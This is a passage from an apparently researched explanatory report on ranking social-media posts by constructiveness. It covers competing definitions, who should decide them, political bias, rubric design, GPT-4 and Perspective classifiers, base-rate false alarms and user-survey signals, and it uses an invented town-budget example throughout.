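Suppose a resident posts this about the budget:

"The council is scrapping the 5.40 bus, which the cleaners take, and keeping the one to the golf club. Nearly everyone on the 5.40 is Black or Asian. That's racist, and the councillors who voted for it should be ashamed."

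The post doesn't meet the definition of constructive used by Saltz and colleagues. It gives specific facts that many readers won't know, which counts in its favor, but it also accuses particular people of racism and tells them to be ashamed, which most raters would probably consider provocative.

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) uses another definition. A comment is constructive if it shows a helpful attitude towards others, for example by objecting to hostile behaviour or siding with a group that others have mistreated. Calling someone racist without giving reasons does not qualify, but a reasoned argument for the charge does. The resident gives reasons and takes the cleaners' side, so the post counts as constructive.

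Changing the wording shows where the definitions part.

| Version of the post | Saltz and colleagues' definition | Dencker and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| "The council is racist." | Fails, because it makes no specific point | Fails, because it gives no reasons |
| The full post | Fails, because it is provocative | Passes |
| The full post, ending after "Asian" with "Can the councillors explain this?" | Passes | Passes |

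A feed that uses Saltz and colleagues' definition would rank the resident's post as constructive only if the resident dropped the accusation. Some people will think that is reasonable if it makes the debate calmer. Others will say the accusation was the main purpose of the post. More data on the post won't settle this disagreement, because both groups can agree on every fact about it.

Raters may also disagree when they use the same definition. Dencker and colleagues had at least three trained students label each of several thousand English tweets. The students' agreement on which tweets were constructive was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The labelling rules allow a comment to be both hateful and constructive. If the resident had added a slur about the councillors, somebody would have to decide whether the comment was still constructive.

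### Who should decide

The company that runs the feed usually decides what counts as constructive, since it writes the code and can test a change within days. It also has the most data, and people know whom to blame. But it doesn't need anyone else to agree with its definition. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) cites a report that Elon Musk, X's owner, had engineers change the ranking in 2023 to promote his own posts to all its users. An owner with that power could also define "constructive" to suit himself. Even a well-meaning company will be tempted to loosen its definition if the constructive feed loses users.

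Leaving the choice to each user avoids imposing one view of good conversation on everybody. MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets people decide how much weight to give constructiveness, and it had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. But on most platforms only a few per cent of people use such controls, according to Stray and colleagues, so whoever sets the default decides for nearly everyone. People may also choose a feed that flatters them. *Alexandria* (2025), which describes a system that lets users pick from a library of values, warns that they could amplify only the values that match their ideology. This approach also gives no say to the family in the refugee shelter, whose safety can depend on what strangers see.

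A representative panel could speak for such people. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes having a representative group of citizens assess the public value of news stories and using their assessments to re-rank the news. A definition from such a panel would have a better claim to public support than one from a company. But if only one resident in ten takes the bus, bus riders will be outnumbered nine to one on a panel that mirrors the town. Somebody also has to choose the panel's questions and decide which rights no majority may override. Stray and colleagues conclude that no method of combining people's preferences is free of such value judgments. It is also unclear which public a panel should represent when a platform operates in many countries.

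Legislatures are elected, and they can bind all platforms at once, so no company loses users to a rival by going first. So far they have mostly avoided defining good content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to disclose the parameters of their recommenders and offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user, as *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) notes. Germany has gone a little further by requiring platforms to meet certain standards of content diversity. Stray and colleagues expect US laws against amplifying particular content to face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

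This reluctance is reasonable because a government that can decide which speech is constructive can label its critics unconstructive. In Myanmar, the military groups that had used Facebook to stir up violence later restricted it to suppress opposition to their coup.

More than one body can share the decision about what counts as constructive. For example, a panel could draft the definitions, a legislature could require platforms to publish them, and users could switch them off. This would at least keep both the government and the platform's owner from defining good speech. It would not settle what to do when the panel and the users disagree, and Stray and colleagues found no widely agreed process for resolving such conflicts.

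### Paternalism and political bias

Critics call it paternalistic to rank posts by what is good for people instead of what they click on. This objection is most convincing when the goal is users' long-term well-being, because the platform is overriding their choices for their own sake. It is weaker when the ranking protects someone else. For example, demoting a false rumour about a refugee shelter protects the people in the shelter rather than the reader.

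Defenders can also answer that clicks don't always show what people want, as the potato-chip model illustrates. And users may not mind. Jia and colleagues showed political feeds to 1,380 American partisans and found that demoting anti-democratic posts did not make them feel their freedom of speech was threatened. But the researchers had prepared the posts for the experiment, and people may mind more when a platform demotes their own posts or their friends' posts.

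Political bias is harder to rule out. In the experiment by Saltz and colleagues, readers rated how favourable the political comments were to each party's voters, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Ranking by constructiveness raised the rating for Republicans from 2.24 to 2.62 and did not significantly change the rating for Democrats. A Democrat might call this a tilt to the right, while a Republican could reply that the original comments were hostile and that even the new ones fell below the midpoint of the scale. Equal results for both parties are a poor test of fairness because one side's posts may break a fair rule more often. A more informative test is to swap the parties' names in a post and see whether its constructiveness score changes.

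The person or model applying the definition can also introduce bias. Shahid and colleagues asked 103 people in India and the United States to choose the more constructive of two comments on threads about Islamophobia or homophobia. Both the participants and GPT-4 preferred comments that weighed opposing views to comments that argued from strict logic, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times more likely to do so. It emphasized politeness and balance, while people gave more weight to logic and facts. Newer models may judge differently, but one with the same bias would favour people who see merit on both sides over those who think, perhaps rightly, that one side is wrong.

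### Protest and real grievances

The most serious objection is that a constructive feed could reduce the reach of people who have good reason to be angry. Kreiss and McGregor argue in *A review and provocation* that polarization looks like a central threat to democracy only if one ignores inequality. Groups struggling for equality often cause polarization, because they challenge an arrangement that suits others. CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, illustrates their argument with the American movements Black Lives Matter, which called for greater equality, and Stop the Steal, which sought to overturn an election. A filter that demotes whatever divides people could treat the two movements as equivalent.

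Peacebuilders have met the same suspicion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Orienting AI Toward Peace Beyond Moderation* (2023) quotes the mediator John Paul Lederach on people who feared that "conflict resolution" was a way to cover up the need for real change. Automated moderation can add to the problem by misclassifying complaints. *Women’s Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces* cites research suggesting that it could flag a person of colour's account of racism as hate speech.

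One reply is that abuse also silences protesters. *It is not all automated and false* (2026) examined how supporters of Iran's government tried to suppress the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Persian-language Twitter. Their main tactic was incivility, which made up almost 40 per cent of the sample, while false information made up 8.4 per cent. A feed that doesn't limit abuse may therefore hurt the weaker side more.

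Designers disagree about whether a feed should also take account of what a movement wants. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* argues that platforms should reward constructive conduct whatever cause it serves, because they are not equipped to judge who is in the right and nobody should give them that power. If Kreiss and McGregor are right, this even-handedness may be a mistake. Jia and colleagues' measure falls in between. It would penalize a call to overturn a fair election, which partly distinguishes the two American movements. But it also penalizes animosity towards the other party, so it could count against a civil rights campaign that blames one party for an injustice.

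Brown suggests protecting angry speakers, without judging them, by guaranteeing each verified account a minimum number of recommendations for a limited number of political posts a week. The resident who wrote about the 5.40 bus would then reach some of her neighbours even if a classifier rated her tone poorly. A calmer neighbour might still reach more people, so the guarantee only partly answers the objection.

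### Is any ranking neutral?

Supporters of constructive feeds often answer these objections by saying that no ranking is neutral. Jia and colleagues argue that existing platforms' feeds already serve values such as engagement and time spent, though the platforms usually don't say so. Even chronological order favours people who post often.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a platform can avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that every choice is equally intrusive or that ranking by constructiveness is right. A critic can accept that chronological order has its own bias and still prefer it, because anyone can check whether the newest post came first. Checking whether the most constructive post came first is much harder, so the resident whose post ends up at the bottom has more reason to suspect that somebody disliked her opinion.

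## Turning a purpose into a scoring rule

The resident whose post ends up at the bottom can challenge the result only if someone has written down how the feed scores posts. A goal such as "less hostility between the parties" is too vague for her to check or for software to apply. To make it exact, a team names the quality it wants to measure, splits it into features that a reader can find in a post, and writes a rubric, meaning the definitions and scoring instructions that raters follow. Raters then score a sample of posts by hand. The team prompts or trains a classifier, compares its scores with the raters', and decides what score is high enough to act on.

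Jia and colleagues took the eight-part measure of anti-democratic attitudes through most of these steps. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) turned the same measure into a filter that re-ranked people's feeds on X as they scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). The two versions differ in ways that affect which posts they catch.

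### Naming the quality

The eight attitudes were a convenient choice because political scientists had already tested questions about them on some 32,000 people. Those questions concern a person's attitudes, such as how warmly she feels towards the other party or whether she thinks her own party should reject an election it loses. A post has no attitudes, so Jia and colleagues chose to rate how much it would promote each attitude in its readers.

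Teams that skip this step can end up measuring the wrong thing. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored text for "toxicity" since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and found that some researchers treated its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility. Other researchers compared the score with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and the best match they could get was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

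Jigsaw's instructions to its raters also differed from its public definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody away from the conversation. The raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not the definition.

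### Writing the rubric

Jia and colleagues gave each post a rating from 1 to 3 on each of the eight factors and added the ratings up, so totals ran from 8 to 24. To rate partisan animosity, they looked for two features: name-calling aimed at a party, and emotion or exaggeration. A post got 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a post contains name-calling than on how much animosity it promotes.

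The full instructions list emotion or exaggeration as a feature for all eight factors. A post that says only "I'm heartbroken about the buses!" gets a 2 on six factors and a total of at least 14, while a calm post with none of the features gets 8. The instructions for social distrust and for opposition to cooperation between the parties list the same two features, so a rater following them literally would always give both factors the same rating.

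There is also a gap in the instructions for "support for undemocratic practices". A post gets 2 if it contains name-calling or emotion but no such support, and 3 if it contains all three. No rating fits a calm post such as "If we lose the vote, we should ignore the result", even though it expresses the support this factor is meant to measure. A team can find such gaps with little effort by writing a calm and an angry version of the same post and scoring both before any rating begins.

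Jia and colleagues suggest balancing this measure against other values to avoid penalizing justified anger. A simpler fix would be to stop counting emotion as a sign of hostility to democracy.

### Rating posts by hand

Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023, chosen to include both popular and obscure ones. Their agreement on the total score was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is again perfect and 0 is chance, far higher than the 0.45 among Dencker and colleagues' students. But the two raters had also written the rubric, so their agreement shows that people who have discussed the instructions at length can apply them consistently, not that a Republican and a Democrat who had never met would do the same.

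Jigsaw used more raters and kept their disagreements. According to Saltz and colleagues, three to ten people tagged each comment, and the label was the share who thought it had the quality in question. If six out of ten called a comment constructive, its label was 0.6. A designer can see from these labels which comments people dispute, although with three raters the label can take only four values.

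Before automating anything, Jia and colleagues tested whether a feed ranked by the hand ratings would do any good, because if it didn't, even a perfect classifier wouldn't help. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six feeds of 60 political posts, or to no feed, and then asked how warm or cold they felt towards the other party. The table compares each group with people who saw the posts ranked by engagement.

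| What participants saw | Change in coldness towards the other party, in degrees |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| High-scoring posts replaced with others | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Posts balanced between the parties | −1.0 (could be chance) |

Moving high-scoring posts down reduced coldness by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with engagement ranking, but did no better than putting the newest posts first. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, even though that is one of the rubric's eight factors. The reduction in coldness occurred mainly among people with weak party loyalties, and the researchers measured it right after participants had spent about seven minutes on an entirely political feed.

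### Handing the rubric to a language model

Nobody can rate every post on a platform by hand. In their second study, Jia and colleagues gave the rubric to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a separate prompt for each factor. They used 205 of the rated posts to improve the prompts and set aside the other 200 for the final test. Testing on separate posts matters because a prompt reworded to fit one set of posts can still do badly on new ones.

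GPT-4's totals ranked the 200 posts much as the raters' totals did, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The results for single factors varied much more, as the table shows. Both columns use Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | Meaning | Agreement between the two raters | Agreement between GPT-4 and the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.89 | 0.81 |
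| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles to help one's party | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other party's supporters | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking undemocratic conduct to get one's own side elected | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party | 0.81 | 0.69 |
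| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other party's supporters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that suit the other party | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Total score | | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On undemocratic practices, GPT-4 agreed with the raters slightly less than would be expected by chance. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such posts, since the raters had given 99 per cent of the test posts the lowest rating. The rubric may also have contributed. Read literally, it gives a 2 to any post with emotion or name-calling, and it's hard to believe that only 1 per cent of political Facebook posts had either. The raters probably used common sense in cases where GPT-4 applied the rubric literally.

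The result for undemocratic candidates shows why accuracy alone can mislead. GPT-4 gave the same rating as the humans on 97.5 per cent of posts, but a program that rated every post 1 without reading it would have matched them on about 99 per cent.

These failures barely affected the total, because rare factors add little to it. That is fine for a team that only wants to make a feed less heated overall, but a team that particularly wants to catch posts about overturning elections would need to collect many more examples before trusting the model.

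In the third study, in June 2023, 558 new participants each saw a feed ranked by engagement, by the two researchers' hand ratings or by GPT-4's ratings. Average coldness towards the other party was 74.8 degrees after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the hand-rated feed and 69.3 after GPT-4's, so GPT-4 could adequately replace the researchers for this purpose.

### From a rating scale to a yes or no

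Piccardi and colleagues needed scores within seconds, while a participant waited for X to load. They started with a filter for political posts, defined broadly to cover officials, activists, social issues, news and current events. GPT-4 labelled 50,000 tweets as political or not, and they used those labels to train a smaller, faster model. They checked the small model on 300 tweets, each labelled by three people. The small model found about 90 per cent of the tweets that most of the raters called political, and 92 per cent of the tweets it flagged were political by that standard.

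Posts that passed the filter went to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheaper and faster than GPT-4. For each of the eight factors, the prompt contained a definition and a yes-or-no question about whether the post expressed it. The number of yeses was the post's score, from 0 to 8, and a post with a score of 4 or more counted as expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the software recorded the factor as absent, so a slow connection could push a hostile post's score below 4.

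The new prompts dropped the lists of features, so emotion no longer added points by rule. But they also differed from the version that Jia and colleagues had validated, which used longer prompts and a three-point scale. With that version, GPT-3.5 had matched the hand ratings about as well as GPT-4 did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 on the total. That result is encouraging for the short questions, though the validation did not cover them.

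A cut-off of four also treats all eight factors as equally serious. Piccardi and colleagues found that some of them tend to occur together. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased treatment of facts form one group, and support for undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates forms another. A bitter post about the other party can therefore reach four without expressing any antidemocratic view. A post that supports violence, vote-rigging and a candidate who promises both scores only three if it expresses none of the other factors, so it keeps its place in the feed. Most such posts probably express animosity too, but a team could catch the rest by letting support for violence meet the cut-off on its own.

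### Scoring good qualities and likely replies

The experimental "bridging" attributes that Jigsaw added to Perspective describe what a feed might favour, unlike the eight factors. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reproduces their definitions, which are paraphrased below.

| Attribute | What the comment does |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-argued points |
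| Curiosity | Asks questions to understand a person or idea better |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings |
| Personal story | Supports its statements with a personal experience |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, or useful detail |
| Affinity | Mentions interests, motives or an outlook shared with someone else |

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used these attributes in two experimental feeds. One ranked posts by the average of their bridging scores. The other also subtracted scores for negative attributes such as insult, identity attack, moral outrage and alienation. Jigsaw had trained the classifiers on human ratings of nearly 12,000 comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and the New York Times. The scores for moral outrage, alienation and scapegoating rose and fell together, so the team averaged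 those three first to avoid counting one quality three times. Jia and colleagues made that kind of mistake with emotion in their rubric.

The resident's post about the 5.40 bus would probably score high for both reasoning and moral outrage. The first feed would reward the reasoning, and the second would also penalize the outrage. The eight-factor filter might not demote her post at all, because she attacks councillors rather than a party. So if a team says only that it is "using a constructiveness classifier", she can tell little about how it would rank her post.

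Attribute scores can also reward a writing style. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example about how to protect appropriate protests, in which ranking by Perspective's attributes picked much longer comments than ranking by engagement did. Longer comments often contain more reasons, so to find out whether length itself raises the score, a team can pad some short comments with empty sentences and score them again.

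For a goal such as respectful disagreement, a team can instead score the replies that a post is likely to draw. It collects old posts, runs a toxicity classifier over the replies to each, and trains a second model to predict from a post's text what share of its replies will be toxic. This method is based on how readers behave, so nobody has to guess what effect a post ought to have. But it holds authors responsible for strangers' abuse, and it inherits the first classifier's mistakes. If that classifier labels a reply that sharply defends the cleaners as toxic, support for the resident's post will be counted as abuse.

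### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. As recently as September, MySky, the Bluesky feed with a constructiveness slider, was building its score on classifiers developed through Perspective, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. Unless MySky has its own copies of those classifiers, it will have to replace them within weeks.

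No single service takes over. Hartmann and colleagues compare several candidates:

- Detoxify is open-source, but it learned from Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18. Its own documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts harmful content into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.
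- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models that anyone can download. They take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so the quality of the definition depends on whoever writes it.

These are tools for finding harmful text, so a team that wants to score curiosity or reasoning will probably have to write its own rubric and give it to a general language model, as Jia and colleagues did.

A feed should record the exact version of any scoring model it uses. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. A feed with a fixed cut-off would suddenly have started treating the same posts differently, and its operators might not have known why.

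### Why software cannot read intent

Software can only infer an author's intent, because the same sentence can come from someone who means it, someone who is joking or someone who wants a fight. The rubrics described here therefore rate either a post's likely effect on readers (Jia and colleagues) or what its text expresses (Piccardi and colleagues). What a post expresses can also differ from its effect on readers, as in three more invented posts about the buses.

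| Post | What the words suggest | What the author is probably doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Great news, no more 5.40! Cleaners love a two-hour walk." | Praising the council | Attacking the decision through sarcasm |
| "A man at the meeting called bus passengers 'scroungers' and nobody objected." | Insulting passengers | Reporting an insult by quoting it |
| "Stop calling my mum a scrounger. She cleans your office." | Insulting someone in anger | Answering an insult, known as counter-speech |

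Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled counter-speech as hateful, over-flagged slurs that the insulted group uses for itself, and missed hatred that relies on hints and background knowledge. They connect these errors to the way Perspective scored short texts without information about who was speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. It also processed only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long comment could go undetected.

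More context helps a model judge a post. Piccardi and colleagues put the word "Quoting" before any text that came from another post, and added the title and description of linked articles. One team in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had its model explain each post before scoring it and told it to watch for irony. On X, that team then left out posts that seemed sarcastic or made no sense on their own. This was sensible for a feed that inserted posts by strangers, but it would also keep the joke about the two-hour walk from ever getting a boost, however good its point.

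To recognize counter-speech reliably, a system may need the conversation so far and details about the speaker and the target, but using this context means holding more personal data about people who are already targets of abuse. Even then, any judgment about motives would be a guess, so a rubric should describe what raters can observe in the post, and an "intent" label should refer only to what the author appears to be doing.

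### Errors that fall on particular groups

A classifier can be accurate on average and still score what some groups write unfairly. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence names a gay identity. Later research summarized by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Outsiders could measure these gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not published who its raters were.

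This evidence concerns Perspective and older classifiers, so a team can't use it to estimate how often a current language model makes the same mistakes. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that misinterprets how a community talks may also misjudge its politics. Shahid and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed a stronger preference than people did for comments that weigh both sides, which is a reason to expect some stylistic bias.

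Political differences are particularly hard to interpret. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier flagged 34 per cent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 per cent of those in Democrats'. Perhaps X was showing Republicans more hostile posts, or perhaps the model was more likely to label the kind of posts Republicans get as hostile. To find out, the team would need raters from both parties to label a sample from each set of feeds without seeing the model's answers. It could then compare how often the model wrongly flags harmless posts in each. It would need the same comparison for every dialect and language the feed serves, since an overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group.

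### When most posts are harmless

Even a fairly accurate classifier raises many false alarms when the posts it looks for are rare. Its accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of qualifying posts it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other posts it does not flag.

In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the classifier flagged 10.6 per cent of the posts people saw before the re-ranking began. Suppose that 106 of 1,000 posts actually qualify, and assume a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

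| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying posts | 90 | 16 | 106 |
| Other posts | 89 | 805 | 894 |
| Total | 179 | 821 | 1,000 |

The classifier catches 90 posts and wrongly flags 89, so a flag is right only about half the time. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that qualify, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

Share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

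Raising specificity to 98 per cent would cut the false alarms from 89 to about 18, and five flags in six would be right. A filter for political posts, which the study used mainly to save time and money, can reduce false alarms by a similar amount. About 32 per cent of the posts in the study were political. If a perfect filter first removed the 680 non-political posts, only 214 harmless posts would remain, and the original classifier would wrongly flag about 21 of them.

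The 10.6 per cent is the share of posts the classifier flagged, not a share confirmed by people. With a specificity of 90 per cent, the classifier would flag about 10 per cent of posts even if none qualified, so under the assumed error rates, fewer than 1 per cent would really qualify. With a specificity of 98 per cent, about 10 per cent would qualify. Knowing how common such posts are in a feed requires measuring the classifier's errors on posts from that feed.

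The same problem affects scores that look like probabilities. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a set of comments, half of which were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean only about a 22 per cent chance in a feed where 10.6 per cent of posts were toxic. A cut-off taken from another project can therefore be far too low.

It's better to set the cut-off by reading posts with different scores and deciding which are fit to show, as the team that screened for sarcasm did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Another team deployed its model, which estimated whether both parties would value a post, without systematic validation. How strict to be depends on what happens to flagged posts, since a wrongly flagged post loses all its readers if it is removed but only some if it drops a few places.

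### A sample specification

The specification below describes an invented feed meant to help Dana's town understand its budget vote. The numbers are starting points for a pilot.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Residents should understand what the budget changes and why people support or oppose it. |
| Posts covered | Posts about the town budget. The puppy and everything else keep their usual score. |
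| Construct | An informative post gives a reader something specific to learn, check or answer. |
| Features | One point each for naming a budget item, amount or date; giving a source or first-hand experience; giving a reason for or against; and asking a genuine question. |
| Examples | The explainer that cites page 12 gets 2, for an amount and a source. The full post about the 5.40 bus gets 2, for a budget item and a reason. "The council is racist" gets 0. |
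| Exclusions | Raters take off nothing for anger, swearing, dialect or criticism of officials, and don't treat quoted words as the author's own. Threats and abuse go to the moderators. |
| Unclear posts | If sarcasm or missing context leaves the meaning in doubt, the post keeps its usual score. The same applies if the model fails to answer. |
| Human labels | Five residents rate each of 1,000 posts. They include bus passengers, drivers, and supporters and opponents of the budget. The team keeps every rating, including disagreements. |
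| Classifier | A language model of a recorded version answers one yes-or-no question per feature. The team refines the prompts on 500 posts and tests them on the other 500. |
| Cut-off | A post with 2 or more points qualifies for a boost. |
| Test before launch | At least 80 per cent of the posts that qualify should also qualify according to most raters. The team reports missed posts and false alarms separately for each feature, language, dialect and side of the vote, and collects more posts for any group too small to judge. |
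| Changes and appeals | The team publishes the rubric, repeats the test whenever the model or prompt changes, and has a person recheck any post whose author asks. |

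## Using surveys and cross-group approval as signals

The sample specification and Jigsaw's bridging attributes both score a post by its text. A ranking system can also use people's opinions of the post. The platform can survey some of them, or it can look for posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Neither signal requires software to analyze the post's content, which helps with video and with languages that classifiers handle badly.

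### Turning a few answers into a score for everyone

An item-level survey asks a user about one post or video, for example whether it was worth her time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop for outside researchers and staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys.

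Platforms usually put survey questions to a random sample of users. Likes are less representative, because a small share of users gives most of them and organized groups can add more. Likes are also ambiguous, since someone who likes a singer's picture from the Grammys may care about the awards, the singer or her dress.

Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, uses survey answers to help rank videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the app picks some viewing sessions at random each day and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta turns each answer into a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict the yeses. The small model's main inputs are the ranking system's existing predictions of what a user will do. Because those exist for every user and video, the small model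 can estimate how a user would answer about a video they were never asked about. That estimate becomes another term in the value model, where a high estimate modestly boosts the video and a low one pushes it down.

Meta had previously used a rule of thumb to guess people's interests. Users agreed that a video matched their interests for only 48.3 per cent of the matches the rule predicted, compared with 63.2 per cent for the model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The better ratings are the least surprising result, since Meta had trained the model on the same survey question. Meta also reports that retention improved, but gives no figure.

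Predicting survey answers is hard. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful, because a feed chooses a few posts from a very large pool. If scores follow a bell curve, picking the top tenth of posts by predicted answer raises the average actual answer by about a third of a standard deviation. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics, so a model that is accurate on average can still predict poorly on the subjects that matter most.

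*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) aims to train the ranking function itself on both plentiful behavioural data and scarce survey answers, instead of adding a survey score as a separate term.

### The question matters

Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers a lot. Participants in the workshop had often seen large differences between answers to whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

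Platforms can abuse this flexibility. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That choice may have been sensible, but it means the company had decided what to demote before it asked anyone. A platform that wants its survey to count as evidence of what users think should publish every question it tried, including those it dropped.

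In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions on a large video feed. They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, then checked how much a person's answer about one video helped predict whether that person would come back the next day.

| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
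|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Also whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| Also how well it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Also how likely the user was to return for more like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. Meta uses the question about interests for Reels and says it improved retention there. Both findings can be true, because one answer about one video may reveal little about a person's plans for tomorrow, while thousands of better-matched videos still bring more people back.

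The winning question, which asks users how likely they are to return, is also the one closest to what the company wants. Dana's answer wouldn't show whether she is glad to return. In the potato-chip model, a user who can't stop reading might truthfully answer "very likely" about a feed that is almost worthless to her. Asking users which posts they want to see also has limits. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets this way reduced anger and hostility but could also reinforce echo chambers, in which people hear mainly from their own side.

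### From predicted answers to a new order

Bakhshi and colleagues used the predicted answers cautiously. Their model gives each video a probability *p* that the user would say she is likely to return for more like it. The ranking system then adjusts the video's existing score:

- If *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, *α*.
- If *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts *β* × (0.38 − *p*), so the penalty grows as *p* falls.
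- Otherwise it leaves the score alone.

The table applies this to three invented videos, with *α* set at 0.1 and *β* at 0.5.

| Video | Existing score | *p* | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street prank | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Pasta recipe | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bicycle repair | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.65 |

The team set the upper cut-off so that about 80 per cent of boosts would go to videos the user actually felt positive about. For demotions, it accepted that about 40 per cent would be mistakes.

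In a 14-day experiment, taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and reports of content by 1.36 per cent. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the true gain could be close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a two-week experiment can't establish longer-term value for users.

### Who answers

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform shows a question to 500 daily users and 500 occasional ones. Fifty daily users answer and 40 of them are satisfied, but only ten occasional users answer and four of them are satisfied. The raw result is 44 out of 60, or 73 per cent. But each daily user who answered represents ten people, and each occasional user who answered represents fifty. Weighting the answers accordingly gives 60 per cent.

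Bakhshi and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They estimated how likely each kind of user was to respond, based on characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, and used the estimates to weight the answers. This corrects only for differences the platform has recorded. If people in a bad mood skip the survey, and nothing in the data reveals their mood, the results will still make users seem happier than they are. The survey also misses people who have already left the platform.

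Surveys also take more effort than clicks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* found that platforms often use surveys to track general sentiment but not to rank posts, because surveys take effort to design, give noisy results and annoy people who have to answer often. Pinterest is one exception. It asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and uses the answers to assess new ranking models before launch. Using surveys for ranking is less common than the workshop's five out of seven suggests, perhaps because the workshop drew people from very large companies with an interest in the subject.

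### Quality scores and the evidence from platforms

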